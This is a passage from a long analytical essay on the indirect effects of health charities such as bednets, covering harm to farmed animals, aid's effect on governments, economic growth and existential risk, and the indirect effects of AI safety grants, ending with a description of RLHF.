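Saving a life appears to affect animals much more than raising an income does. An extra person in Nigeria adds about 400 bird-days a year, based on 1.12 birds alive per person. An extra $1,000 of income adds about 13 animal-days, although the two counts weigh suffering differently. Grilo therefore favours programmes that improve people's lives without lengthening them, such as mental health care. Harm to animals can change a ranking even when it is smaller than the benefit to people. In the earlier comparison of malaria prevention (254 units) with clubfoot treatment (240 units), harm equal to 6% of the value of the lives saved would put clubfoot treatment ahead.

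### Richer diets and smaller families

A child saved in Malawi today may still be eating meat in the 2080s. If the number of chickens per person grows by 3% a year, the average over the next 60 years will be 0.54, and saving the child still does more good than harm under Plant's assumption that u is 1. At 5% growth, the average is about 1.2, and saving the child does more harm than good. Weathers estimated at least a 10 to 20% chance that meat substitutes or welfare campaigns would change meat consumption in developing countries. Bogosian replied that cheap factory-farmed meat could also become entrenched there first.

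The harm is also smaller when parents have fewer children after one survives. With a replacement ratio of 0.5, saving a child adds only half a person's worth of meat eating, so the figure of 2.31 for Nigeria falls to about 1.2. But if a donor regards the births that don't happen as a loss, the benefit also falls by half and the ratio stays at 2.31.

### Animals whose lives may be good

If farmed animals have good lives, u is negative and meat eating adds to the value of saving people. In the discussion of Weathers's post, a reader reported the scores that Norwood, who co-wrote *Compassion by the Pound*, gives to American chickens. Chickens raised for meat score +3, meaning their lives are worth living. Their parents score −4, but there is only one parent for every 144 birds. On these scores, eating chicken makes animals better off overall. Eating eggs does not, because caged hens score −8.

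The reader who reported the scores disagreed with them, and the evidence Plant cites also suggests they are too high. John Webster, a veterinary scientist, said in 1991 that chickens raised for meat are in chronic pain for the last fifth of their lives. The case that chickens have good lives is stronger for backyard birds in Malawi than for birds in American sheds.

The effects on wild animals could matter more than the effects on farmed ones. Human population growth has reduced the share of the planet where wild animals live. If most of them suffer more than they enjoy life, as Tomasik argues, then having fewer of them is an improvement that might outweigh the harm on farms. If their lives are good, their loss is a further harm. Plant leaves wild animals out because the question is too uncertain, and Greaves raises the same kind of doubt about bednets in general.

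Some donors cite effects on wild animals to justify giving to health charities. In *5 considerations for personal donations*, donors who take the meat-eater problem seriously suggest that the loss of wild habitat might offset it. A reader replied that anyone who believes this should pay to reduce wild animals' suffering directly. *The Marginal $100m Would Be Far Better Spent on Animal Welfare* favours work such as humane slaughter, because it has less effect on how many animals exist.

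### The choice of charity matters more

In the 2024 discussion *How do you deal with the meat eater problem*, Ben Millwood argued that when someone donates to a health charity, by far the biggest harm to animals comes from not giving the money to an animal charity. Carl Shulman had made a similar point in reply to Bogosian in 2015.

By Grilo's figures, sixty years of an average Nigerian diet cause harm equal to 126 healthy years of human life. Grilo estimates that campaigns to free hens from cages prevent harm equal to 4.59 of these years per dollar, and campaigns for chickens raised for meat prevent 1.67. Preventing as much harm as the diet causes would therefore cost $27 to $75. Saving the person would cost about $5,000, judging by the cost of saving a life with nets in Uganda. The same amount spent on the campaigns would prevent 66 to 182 times as much harm as the diet causes.

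The estimates for the campaigns are uncertain, but the comparison doesn't depend much on how highly a donor values animals, because a lower value shrinks both the harm from saving lives and the benefit of the campaigns. A donor who worries about the meat-eater problem therefore has a much stronger reason to support animal charities than to avoid health charities. Grilo accepts that the problem is mostly a distraction from that choice. It still matters to donors who will give only to human charities, and to those who want above all to avoid causing harm.

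### How evaluators treat animals

GiveWell's moral weights do not include animals. *PSA for vegan donors* (2025) reports that GiveWell confirmed this after receiving an objection to the idea of giving poor families livestock. GiveWell said it would not rule out such a programme if it was cost-effective enough. The post distinguishes livestock programmes from malaria prevention, because giving people livestock is certain to harm animals, while saving lives harms them only indirectly, if at all.

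The charity incubator Ambitious Impact, by contrast, considers possible effects on farmed and wild animals for every programme it recommends, according to its head, Joey Savoie. It has still founded several life-saving charities in India and Nigeria, and about a fifth of the organisations it has started aim to help animals.

A GiveWell employee, commenting on Grilo's post in a personal capacity, rejected any moral weight on animals that would imply that saving children is harmful. The employee could not defend this view philosophically, and suspected that a published defence from GiveWell would be just as short. Another commenter called this motivated reasoning. A third thought it sensible to start from a firm conclusion and work backwards, because clever arguments mislead people more often than firm convictions do. The employee's position is coherent, but it rules out high moral weights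 for animals whatever researchers learn about how chickens or shrimp feel.

Bernadette Young objected in 2015 that the argument singles out the poor, although rich people eat most of the meat. By the same reasoning, she said, one should oppose vaccination and universal health care at home. A commenter on Grilo's post added that the argument would also count against consumer-safety laws, and found no convincing way to limit it to charity. The estimates support Young's first point, since the harm per person is about 25 times as large in the United States as in Malawi. But her objection shows only that the argument applies to rich countries too, which Plant accepts.

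The problem arises for anyone, utilitarian or not, who gives to health charities, thinks that enough animal suffering can outweigh a large benefit to a person, and believes that donations should not do more harm than good. GiveWell avoids it by giving animals no weight, so donors who disagree have to account for the effects on animals separately.

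## Does outside aid weaken the governments of the countries that receive it?

When a foreign charity pays for bednets, the health ministry doesn't have to, and over the years the ministry may become less able or willing to look after the country's citizens. The economist Angus Deaton thinks this kind of harm is serious enough that rich countries should give less aid. Aid sometimes damages public services, most clearly when charities hire away government staff. But there is little reason to think the damage from charities providing bednets comes close to outweighing the lives the nets save.

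### Deaton's argument

Governments in rich countries depend on taxpayers, who expect services in return and can vote out politicians who fail to provide them. Deaton (2015), in *How do we improve governance in poor countries?*, argues that aid breaks this bargain. In some countries, mostly in Africa, aid often exceeds half of government spending. Rulers there can manage without collecting much tax, so they don't need their citizens' consent. In principle they answer to donors instead, but donors face pressure at home to help the poor, and need to give the money as much as the rulers need to receive it. The state never becomes good at running clinics or courts, and people stay poor. In a lecture quoted in Oxfam's *Why Angus Deaton is (mostly) wrong to attack aid for undermining politics*, Deaton calls this "one of the strongest arguments against large aid flows".

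A charity that hands out nets pays nothing into the treasury, so it doesn't directly free rulers from raising taxes. But Deaton also objects to aid that bypasses governments. He accepts that giving directly to the poor probably works better at first, but says "poor countries cannot forever have their health services run from abroad". While outsiders provide a service, citizens have less reason to demand it from their own government.

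*Effective altruism's political blind spot* (Clough, 2015) applies a similar argument to the charities that effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money, favour. A charity that works alongside public welfare programmes may reduce pressure on the state, and services for the most disadvantaged may then get worse. Clough thinks randomised trials often miss such effects. A trial that compares villages with and without bed nets can't detect a change in the national government, because both sets of villages have the same one.

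### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill (2019), in *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism*, answers the philosopher Larry Temkin, who had relied heavily on Deaton. He gives three reasons why criticism of aid in general doesn't carry over to the Against Malaria Foundation:

- The critics mostly discuss money that one government gives to another, whereas individual donors give to charities.
- They mostly discuss attempts to make economies grow. Health programmes have a much better record. The eradication of smallpox, with about a third of the money coming from international aid, has saved over 60 million lives since 1980.
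- Donors can choose the best programmes. How well herbal remedies work on average says little about whether turmeric treats depression, and the average aid programme says just as little about nets.

The record of health programmes matters most here because their benefits are large, so only a large harm could cancel them. Deaton agrees about the benefits, and Singer, in a reply to him, quotes his view that there is a strong case for aid against diseases such as HIV and smallpox. But Deaton has also argued that health aid can prop up an oppressive ruler, as he thinks it does in Rwanda, where better care for mothers and children has made President Paul Kagame popular with donors.

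MacAskill's other two reasons do not answer Clough's argument. Charities can compete with public services too, and evaluators pick the best programmes largely through trials that can't detect effects on a national government.

### Do governments collect less tax?

Lucy Martin tested part of Deaton's argument in Uganda with a game in which "citizens" could fine "leaders". Citizens fined leaders 13% more on average when the leader's money came from taxes than when it came from foreign aid, according to *Good governance requires taxes not foreign aid* (2015), an article by Probe International, an advocacy group critical of aid. The effect was stronger among people with more experience paying taxes. This supports the idea that taxpayers are more demanding, but it matters for aid only if governments that receive aid collect less tax.

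Researchers at the International Monetary Fund reported in 2004 and 2012 that grants reduce tax revenue, while loans don't. Clist (2014), in *Foreign Aid and Domestic Taxation*, tried to reproduce the 2012 result and failed. Six countries that were supposedly in the analysis had no tax data. The revenue figures also came from several sources, and the largest of these measured all government revenue, including aid. In years when a country's figures switched sources, its revenue appeared to change by an average of 4.9% of national income, compared with 1.3% in other years.

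Clist's own estimates mostly suggest that aid has a small positive effect on tax revenue. In one of them, aid worth 10% of national income raises tax revenue by about 4%, so a country that collected 14% of its income in tax would collect about 14.6%. That effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Another analysis, of 93 countries, used each country's geographical and cultural distance from donors to isolate the effect of aid. It found that a one-standard-deviation increase in aid lowered tax revenue slightly, by about half a percentage point of national income.

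Jones and Tarp, in *Does foreign aid undermine political institutions?*, looked at the quality of institutions directly and found that aid meant to improve governance strengthens political institutions, especially when it arrives steadily. All comparisons between countries are weak evidence, because donors choose where to send money partly based on how well or badly a country is governed. If MacAskill is right that we can learn little about bed nets from results for aid in general, that includes the reassuring results.

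### Do governments move their money elsewhere?

A ministry that expects foreigners to pay for health care in one region can spend its own budget in another. This resembles funging, except that the money belongs to the recipient government rather than another donor. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) cites two working papers on this, one on Ghana and one on African countries that receive Chinese aid. Both found that governments moved resources away from regions with aid projects, and that health or other outcomes there got worse.

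Moving money between regions leaves total spending the same, so these results don't show that the country as a whole lost. The harm is only the difference between what the money would have achieved in the first region and what it achieves in the second, unless the government spends it on something useless.

### Do charities hire away public staff?

Foreign organisations often pay far more than governments do. Deserranno and colleagues cite figures from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a financial assistant earned $87 a month in government and $583 at an American charity.

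Their own study is the best evidence on what happens next. In 2010 a large international charity was about to send health workers into rural Uganda, and the researchers randomly chose 66 of 127 villages for it to enter. The government had already recruited a volunteer health worker in 73 of these villages. The volunteers visited pregnant women and young children, gave advice and handed out basic medicines. The charity's workers did much the same, but they also earned about $19 a month by selling soap, condoms and other products on their visits.

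In villages that already had a volunteer, the charity hired that person about half the time. The share of households in these villages that received care from any health worker fell by 14 percentage points, or almost a quarter, even though the average number of health workers had risen. The table shows the results over two and a half years, depending on whom the charity hired.

| Villages the charity entered | Change in households receiving care | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 births |
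|---|---|---|
| No government volunteer before | +33 points | −84 |
| Volunteer present, charity hired someone else | +7 points | −39 |
| Volunteer present, charity hired the volunteer | −24 points | +64 |

This is probably because the volunteers spent less time on health care once they had things to sell. Data from elsewhere in Uganda suggest that the charity's workers spent 3 to 5 hours a week on free health services, compared with about 10 for government volunteers.

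The charity still seems to have saved lives overall. It entered 30 villages without a volunteer and 36 with one. If it hired the volunteer in 18 of the 36, the average change in infant deaths was

(30 × −84 + 18 × −39 + 18 × 64)/66 ≈ −31 per 1,000 births.

If the charity had found someone else to hire in all 36 villages, and the results had matched those in the middle row, the figure would have been −59. By this rough calculation, the programme lost nearly half of its potential benefit by hiring away volunteers. The real loss is uncertain, because the sample is small and the researchers did not randomise whom the charity hired. The villages where it hired the volunteer were smaller and may have had nobody else to hire.

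Schools may have suffered too. In villages without a government volunteer, the chance that the local school had opened at all in the past week fell by 5 percentage points, from 89%. The researchers suspect that the charity was employing teachers part-time, though they had no data on teachers. In the published version, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (2025), Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian emphasise that the charity added to government health care where skilled people were easier to find.

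Net campaigns carry less of this risk. In Uganda, the government's village volunteers hand out the nets during national campaigns, so they leave their usual work temporarily but do not change employers. MacAskill accepts that the Against Malaria Foundation may divert some skilled labour, and GiveWell's figure of $47,000 in government staff time for each $1 million of outside money roughly indicates how much.

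### Do politicians take the credit?

Voters may reward a politician for a programme that foreigners paid for, which could help bad leaders stay in office. Raymond Guiteras and Mushfiq Mobarak tested this in 97 villages in Bangladesh, according to *Does Development Aid Undermine Political Accountability in Bangladesh?*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. Some villages had a campaign against open defecation, some had the same campaign plus a public lottery for vouchers that covered 75% of the cost of latrine parts, and some had neither.

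Outside money did not make the elected local leaders withdraw. People in voucher villages were 10 percentage points more likely to have seen or spoken to their leader than people in villages with only the campaign. They also rated their leader 0.6 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. But the campaign alone had lowered ratings by 0.6 points compared with villages that had no programme, perhaps because it taught people what to expect from their leaders. The vouchers therefore only brought ratings back to about what they would have been with no programme.

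The researchers then told some households in the voucher villages that the government had neither paid for the programme nor chosen the villages, which appeared to eliminate the extra credit. Donors can apparently prevent this problem cheaply by saying who paid, but this doesn't address Clough's worry that citizens will stop asking the state for services. The experiment covered one district and measured opinions, not votes. Innovations for Poverty Action, which ran the fieldwork, cited the results against Deaton in an essay but conceded that they may not hold elsewhere.

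### The American aid cuts of 2025

If aid makes governments neglect their own services, they might take more responsibility when the aid stops. The United States had been giving about $12 billion a year in health aid, a fifth of the world total, and GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* (2025) estimates that about half of it could disappear. In Malawi, clinicians and officials told GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, that they had cut back visits to remote communities and were scrambling to maintain HIV testing and treatment.

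The damage varied by disease. The United States restored some malaria funding, and many of the gaps in net campaigns that GiveWell had prepared for did not appear in 2025. HIV programmes were more exposed because they had received around $6 billion a year, compared with $1–2 billion for malaria. GiveWell (2025) also expects that, for political reasons, too little of the remaining HIV money will go to some of the people at highest risk, such as sex workers and men who have sex with men.

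Ending a programme for one disease could also weaken the rest of the health system. A grant for HIV medicine might have paid for training community health workers, improving laboratories or managing supplies for other patients. American money had also supported the systems that counted how many people received treatment. In early December 2025, the figures for the first half of the year, normally published in August, were still missing. Aid had clearly been supporting public health systems, but it may also have been replacing systems that governments would otherwise have built themselves.

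GiveWell's researchers said that governments were changing their priorities and adapting in different ways, but that missing data made the results very hard to measure. Even good data on health budgets would be hard to interpret. If a government replaced 40 cents of every dollar of aid it lost, aid had probably been displacing some public money, unless the government was paying for an emergency by cutting spending on schools or roads. If it replaced nothing, aid may never have displaced public money, or decades of aid may have left the government unable to raise more.

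Deaths after aid is suddenly withdrawn can show that the aid was keeping people alive, but not whether the country would have a better health service today if it had received less aid since the 1980s. Donors could learn more about dependence by withdrawing aid gradually, with years of notice and at different times in similar districts.

### Could the harm outweigh the benefit of nets?

Suppose a government cuts its own health spending by x dollars for each dollar that donors spend on nets. Let v be the good a dollar of that spending did, and w the good it does in its new use, both as a share of the good done by a dollar spent on nets. The loss, as a share of the nets' value, is

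x(v − w).

If x is 0.5, v is 0.4 and w is 0.1, the loss is 15%, and GiveWell's 2023 estimate for Uganda would fall from 15.5 times cash to about 13. If x is no more than 1, the loss can cancel the whole benefit only if the government's dollar did at least as much good as a dollar spent on nets. The loss of staff time is also unlikely to reverse the result. If $47,000 of government time did as much good per dollar as nets, losing it would reduce the benefit by 4.7%. The time would have to do about 21 times as much good per dollar as nets to cancel the benefit.

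Worse government over decades, Deaton's main concern, could do far more damage. If nets do 15.5 times as much good per dollar as cash, each dollar spent on them would have to do as much harm as taking $15.50 from very poor households to cancel the benefit. Aid averages about 8% of national income in Clist's data. If every dollar of aid did $15.50 of harm, recipient countries would lose about 1.3 times their actual income every year, so they would be more than twice as rich without aid. The growth research MacAskill cites finds either a modest positive effect of aid or one too small to detect. A dollar spent on nets also probably does less to reduce rulers' dependence on taxpayers than a dollar paid to the treasury.

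However, averages can hide rare disasters. Suppose a country's people consume $30 billion a year, and an entrenched dictatorship would reduce that by a fifth for ten years, a loss of $60 billion. Spending $100 million on nets does as much good as giving $1.55 billion in cash. Even if every lost dollar came from the very poor, the nets would have to raise the chance of such a dictatorship by 2.6 percentage points to do more harm than good. None of the studies suggests an effect that large, but they can't rule out an increase of half a percentage point, which would remove about a fifth of the benefit.

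MacAskill argues that if each donation does more good than harm, a million donations do too. That may be wrong if the harm grows faster than the amount of aid. For example, a government might keep collecting taxes when aid pays for 5% of its budget but stop trying at 50%. MacAskill knows of no evidence for such a pattern. In Clist's estimates, aid reduces tax revenue overall only when it exceeds 65% of national income, which is true of 0.3% of the sample. However, extra aid would start to reduce revenue at about half that level.

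GiveWell's model of mosquito nets has no entry for weaker government accountability. The effect is hard to estimate because nobody can randomise national governments, it could go in either direction, and most of the harm would come long after a trial had ended. Evaluators should therefore give it a wide range rather than leaving it out, which treats it as zero. The effect probably also varies between charities, since one that hires permanent health workers where few people have the skills poses a greater risk than a net campaign. Evaluators could measure the effect of this hiring now by asking how many of a charity's workers came from public jobs and whether anyone replaced them.

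## Does making people healthier and richer improve the long-run future?

If healthier and richer people go on to solve other problems, most of the value of a bednet could come from what its users and their descendants do later. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued in 2013 that this is plausible. The main objection is that such progress also brings dangerous technology sooner. In some growth models, faster progress makes the world safer anyway, but only under conditions that may not hold.

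### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky argued in a post on GiveWell's blog that making people healthier and richer improves the long-run future, though he admitted that he had done little empirical research on the question. Since the Industrial Revolution, life has improved on nearly every measure, and rich countries do better than poor ones on life expectancy, education, civil rights and reported happiness. Many fears about technology have not come true. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, soared in the mid-twentieth century and are now much lower. Environmentalism, civil rights movements and foreign aid all gained strength as countries grew richer.

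His explanation is that people with more money, information and security take on problems they would once have had to ignore. They help others, who may do the same, so the indirect benefits of a gift could "swamp the first-order effects".

Karnofsky concluded that cost-effectiveness estimates are even less reliable than they look, and that it is especially valuable to help people who are well placed to contribute to society. The second conclusion is in tension with helping the very poorest, who usually have the least chance to contribute. He also concluded that work on any problem may help to solve the others, so the most important problem is not always the best one to fund. For example, a donor who cares only about women's education might do best by buying bednets.

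### How large are the indirect benefits?

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that a correlation between wealth and good lives does not prove that wealth causes good lives, though he thought that each probably causes the other. He also doubted that the effect was large. Extra money matters less to people who already have more, and the world economy was producing $70 trillion a year, so it would take a lot of untargeted wealth to improve lives much.

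A rough calculation supports Ord's second point. In 2013, $70 trillion came to about $10,000 per person. If doubling anyone's income is equally valuable, a dollar is worth 20 times as much to someone on $500 as to someone on $10,000. A dollar given to the poorer person would therefore have to generate about $20 for people on average incomes for its indirect benefits to match its direct benefit.

Ord added that aid had mostly failed to make poor countries grow, while health aid had succeeded. Karnofsky thought the evidence on growth was inconclusive, because countries with more obstacles to growth tend to attract more aid. But he agreed that his post was far from proving that indirect benefits are large. He meant only to show that comparisons between charities are less clear than they seem.

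### Would they change the ranking?

Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed that indirect effects matter but didn't think they were a reason for donors to care less about the size of a problem. If solving one problem helps people ten times as much as solving another, he would expect its indirect benefits to be about ten times as large. The ranking changes only if the ratio of indirect to direct benefits differs between the two problems. He also doubted that buying bednets could be a better way to track asteroids or reform scientific publishing than paying for those things directly.

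Karnofsky answered with an invented example. A donor can take a 10% chance of solving problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, or a 0.1% chance of solving problem Y, which would save a million. Looking only at direct effects, X is worth 100 expected lives and Y is worth 1,000. Now suppose that each person saved has a 1% chance of working on the remaining problem, with the same odds of success as the donor. If the donor solves X, about ten of the survivors will try to solve Y, and their combined chance is

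1,000 × 1% × 0.1% = 1%.

A 1% chance of saving a million people is worth 10,000 lives, which is ten times the value of working on Y directly. Karnofsky concluded that X is better by about a factor of ten. But the survivors can work on Y only if the donor solves X first, and the chance of that is 10%. The full values are

X: 10% × (1,000 + 10,000) = 1,100

Y: 0.1% × (1,000,000 + 1,000) ≈ 1,001.

Y gets the extra 1,000 because about 10,000 of the million survivors would work on X and would almost certainly solve it. X is therefore better by about 10%. If only 0.9% of survivors worked on the other problem, X and Y would be equal. The example still supports part of Karnofsky's point, since indirect effects reduce a tenfold gap to about 10%.

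Beckstead objected that the example works only because solving Y does a thousand times as much good as solving X. He later decided that the example might apply where success is all-or-nothing and would change the world, and Karnofsky agreed that it applied only in such cases.

Beckstead thought that causes differ less in how much good they do once indirect effects are counted. Programmes seem to differ less in how much they empower people than in how much immediate good they do, partly because the people who contribute most are often the hardest to help. Suppose one programme does 10 units of direct good and 30 of indirect good, and another does 1 and 20. The first does 10 times as much direct good as the second, but only about twice as much good in total. A modest error in the estimated costs could then reverse their ranking.

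### Which measure of progress matters?

In August 2013 Karnofsky and Beckstead discussed these questions by phone with Robert Wiblin, Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. In the transcript, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), Christiano says that people understand very little about the long-run effects of reducing poverty or speeding up technology. He wanted GiveWell to put somewhat more effort into finding out.

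Shulman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that the answer depends on whether one measures total output or income per person. Spending on drug research grows with the total size of the economy, while peace and good government seem to rise with income per person. India and Pakistan can afford nuclear weapons because they are large, even though many of their people are poor. A donor who worries about war might therefore care more about incomes in such countries than about world output.

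Nets raise total output in Uganda but barely change income per person, according to the earlier rough calculation. They therefore look good to a donor who wants a larger world economy, but close to neutral to one who thinks peace depends on income per person.

Karnofsky doubted that more research would settle such questions. He said studies of how health affects fertility or economic growth had never given him enough confidence to drop a charity. Learning how much further money goes in poor countries had changed his mind, but he expected long-run questions to be harder to answer. Another participant suggested paying half a dozen people to work on them for a couple of years, but expected that this would probably produce few concrete recommendations.

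In December 2013, Shulman published a list of possible measures in *what proxies to use for flow through*. It includes total output, population, the sum of the logarithms of people's incomes, test scores, the number of nuclear weapons, the frequency of wars and the efficiency of production. Changes in some of these can both help and harm; a richer world, for example, is better able to deflect asteroids but also to do great harm. Shulman warned that raising one measure through outside intervention may not improve the others that usually rise with it. *five ways to handle flow through effects* lists this kind of research among a donor's options, but describes it as slow, costly and possibly impossible for many questions.

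### Does faster growth make a catastrophe more likely?

Shulman called the net effect of general technological progress ambiguous, because it makes people richer but also brings dangerous technologies sooner. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that faster growth at first raises the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent loss) but improves humanity's chances in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the argument with a simpler model in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

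In the basic version, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If one stage of technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year and lasts for 100 years, the chance of a catastrophe during that stage is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is about 4.9%. Stopping progress is the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe certain if the risk continues forever. If later stages never become safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, though faster progress might bring it sooner.

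Later stages could become safer because richer societies can spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the yearly risk as

c × Aᵅ × xᵝ,

where c is a constant, A is the most that society could consume with its technology, and x is the share it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, by banning a risky process or paying to detect pandemics, for example. Long-run survival is possible if two conditions hold:

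- β is greater than α, so that a society can lower the risk by putting all its new wealth into safety.
- Each further doubling of consumption is worth less than the one before. If every doubling is worth the same, as GiveWell's unit of value assumes, the yearly risk falls too slowly and catastrophe is certain eventually.

When both conditions hold, the risk rises while people are poor and want to consume everything they can, then falls as they become rich enough to care more about safety. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have found a similar curve in models of pollution.

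Some evidence suggests that wealth has this effect. Health's share of American spending has risen dramatically, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. *Book Review*, an online summary of an earlier version of the paper, repeats Aschenbrenner's example of the 1918 flu. The flu was arguably deadlier than Covid and killed younger people, but American cities restricted public life for only about a month on average.

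The gain from faster growth is small in the authors' example, where the risk today is 0.1% a year and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. At the same rate, moving the world forward by one day would raise it by about two in a million. With world output at $70 trillion and growing 2% a year, a one-day advance would take a permanent increase in output of about $3.8 billion a year.

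### When the danger comes from change itself

The result is different if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than living with existing ones. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power z. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^z but halves the time spent at each stage, so the sum of the yearly risks is multiplied by 2^(z − 1).

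| How the yearly risk depends on speed | z | Effect of doubling the speed on cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, as with existing nuclear weapons | 0 | Halves it |
| In proportion, as when each experiment carries a fixed risk | 1 | No change |
| More than in proportion, as when simultaneous experiments make each other more dangerous | 2 | Doubles it |

If society responds well to the extra danger by spending on safety, a brief acceleration can lower cumulative risk even when z is well above 1. But the model assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, which is realistic for monitoring sewage for new viruses but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

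In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high, which still allows for growth that is too fast. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, presents the paper as a case against slowing down. But it quotes a passage saying that faster growth makes new experiments more dangerous overall if their risk rises more than in proportion to their pace.

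### What if safety does not keep up?

*Book Review* quotes Shulman's main criticism of the earlier paper, which is that it treats the world as a single decision-maker weighing consumption against danger. Such a world would have no nuclear arsenals, because it would not pay for weapons to use against itself. It would also have prepared for Covid after the SARS outbreak. The long restrictions of 2020 suggest that rich societies will give up a lot for safety once a danger is visible. But their lack of preparation suggests that they do too little beforehand, which is when they would need to act to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone.

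Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. In their example, safety improves on a fixed timetable, so that the yearly risk after t years is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk comes to 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. Faster growth is dangerous when the work that makes technology safe does not speed up with it.

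This matters most for AI, because the benefits of growth arrive slowly in the model. In the authors' example, the yearly risk does not begin to fall for about another 25 years. A reader of Aschenbrenner's draft objected that powerful AI could arrive before the benefits of growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the curve might not hold if countries do not coordinate, or if AI systems' values become fixed before people understand the risk.

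Slowing AI development helps only if people use the extra time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI developer that can divide its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. In the model, a slower pace alone doesn't change the danger of each advance, and it adds months of exposure to existing models. In a scenario based on one forecasting group's judgements, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. It falls to 8% if the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original path while still putting its spare computing power into safety. The benefit depends on how much safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

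### Clancy's estimate for science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy tries to weigh the benefits of faster science against one danger, the use of engineered viruses as weapons. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

If a doubling of income is worth the same to everyone, a dollar is worth about 94 times as much to one of GiveDirectly's Rwandan recipients, who consume $533 a year, as to someone on $50,000. Ordinary science spending would then do slightly less good than giving cash to very poor people, and far less than buying bed nets. Grants that make other people's research more productive might do much more good than ordinary science spending.

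Clancy then asks how bad the new dangers would have to be to cancel the benefits. Leaving aside the end of civilisation, they would have to raise the yearly death rate by about 0.15 percentage points, or about 12 million extra deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. Clancy compares this with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people, half of them specialists and half generalists with good forecasting records, debated such risks. The forecasts imply far fewer deaths.

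| Chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| By 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| By 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |

Including the risk of extinction changes the result. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the generalists' do. In one version of the model, a donor who trusts the specialists should not want to speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, while a donor who trusts the generalists would reach that conclusion only if they valued the future enormously. Clancy leans towards the generalists, but the case for faster science depends heavily on which group is trusted.

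The estimate also leaves out risks from AI itself. Clancy describes a case in which AI eventually provides a defence against engineered viruses, but grants to university science do not change when that defence arrives. Faster progress in biology would then make the viruses possible sooner without speeding up the defence. The same problem arises in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of safety on a fixed timetable.

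### What this means for health charities

These models concern the world's most advanced technology, which bednets affect very little. A Ugandan farmer who earns slightly more because of a net adds almost nothing to the pace of virus research or to what rich governments spend on preventing pandemics. The models therefore give donors little reason to expect nets to make a global catastrophe more or less likely. This doesn't refute Karnofsky's broader hope that people who are better off will do good in ways nobody can predict, but the size of that effect remains uncertain.

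The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has defended seeking such ripple effects. But GiveWell chose nets because they avert deaths cheaply, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were also the best way to improve the distant future. Gregory Lewis calls this problem suspicious convergence. If long-run value were unrelated to health benefits, the best of 100 programmes for health would have only a 1% chance of also being the best for the long run. Beckstead's proportionality argument makes the coincidence more likely among similar health programmes, but it gives much less reason to think that nets do more for the long run than work aimed at it directly, such as preventing pandemics.

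Some funders now treat growth as a cause in its own right. In 2025 Coefficient Giving announced a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress, and chose Clancy to lead it. GiveWell now has a team for programmes that raise incomes, but its models still leave out effects on the long-run course of society.

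## What indirect effects have AI safety grants and research had?

AI safety grants go to people who study the world's most advanced technology and sometimes to people who build it, whereas bednets barely affect that technology. The grants fund research on making AI systems do what people intend, tests for dangerous abilities, policy work and training for newcomers. Their direct effect is a lower chance of catastrophe, which nobody can observe because history runs only once and a world with a 9% chance of catastrophe usually looks the same as one with a 10% chance. The effect can also be worthwhile even if it is tiny. At about $5,000 per death averted, $1 million spent on nets saves about 200 young children. Counting only people alive today, and all deaths equally, a $1 million safety grant would match that if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 40 million.

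Evaluators can measure the direct effect of bed nets but have to guess at most of the indirect ones. The indirect effects of AI safety grants and research are often easier to see, because they include popular products, large companies and new fortunes. People disagree about whether these would have existed anyway, and whether they make a catastrophe more likely.

### Training models from human feedback

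In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people repeatedly choose the better of two outputs from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. They used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

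Christiano saw the method as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022.

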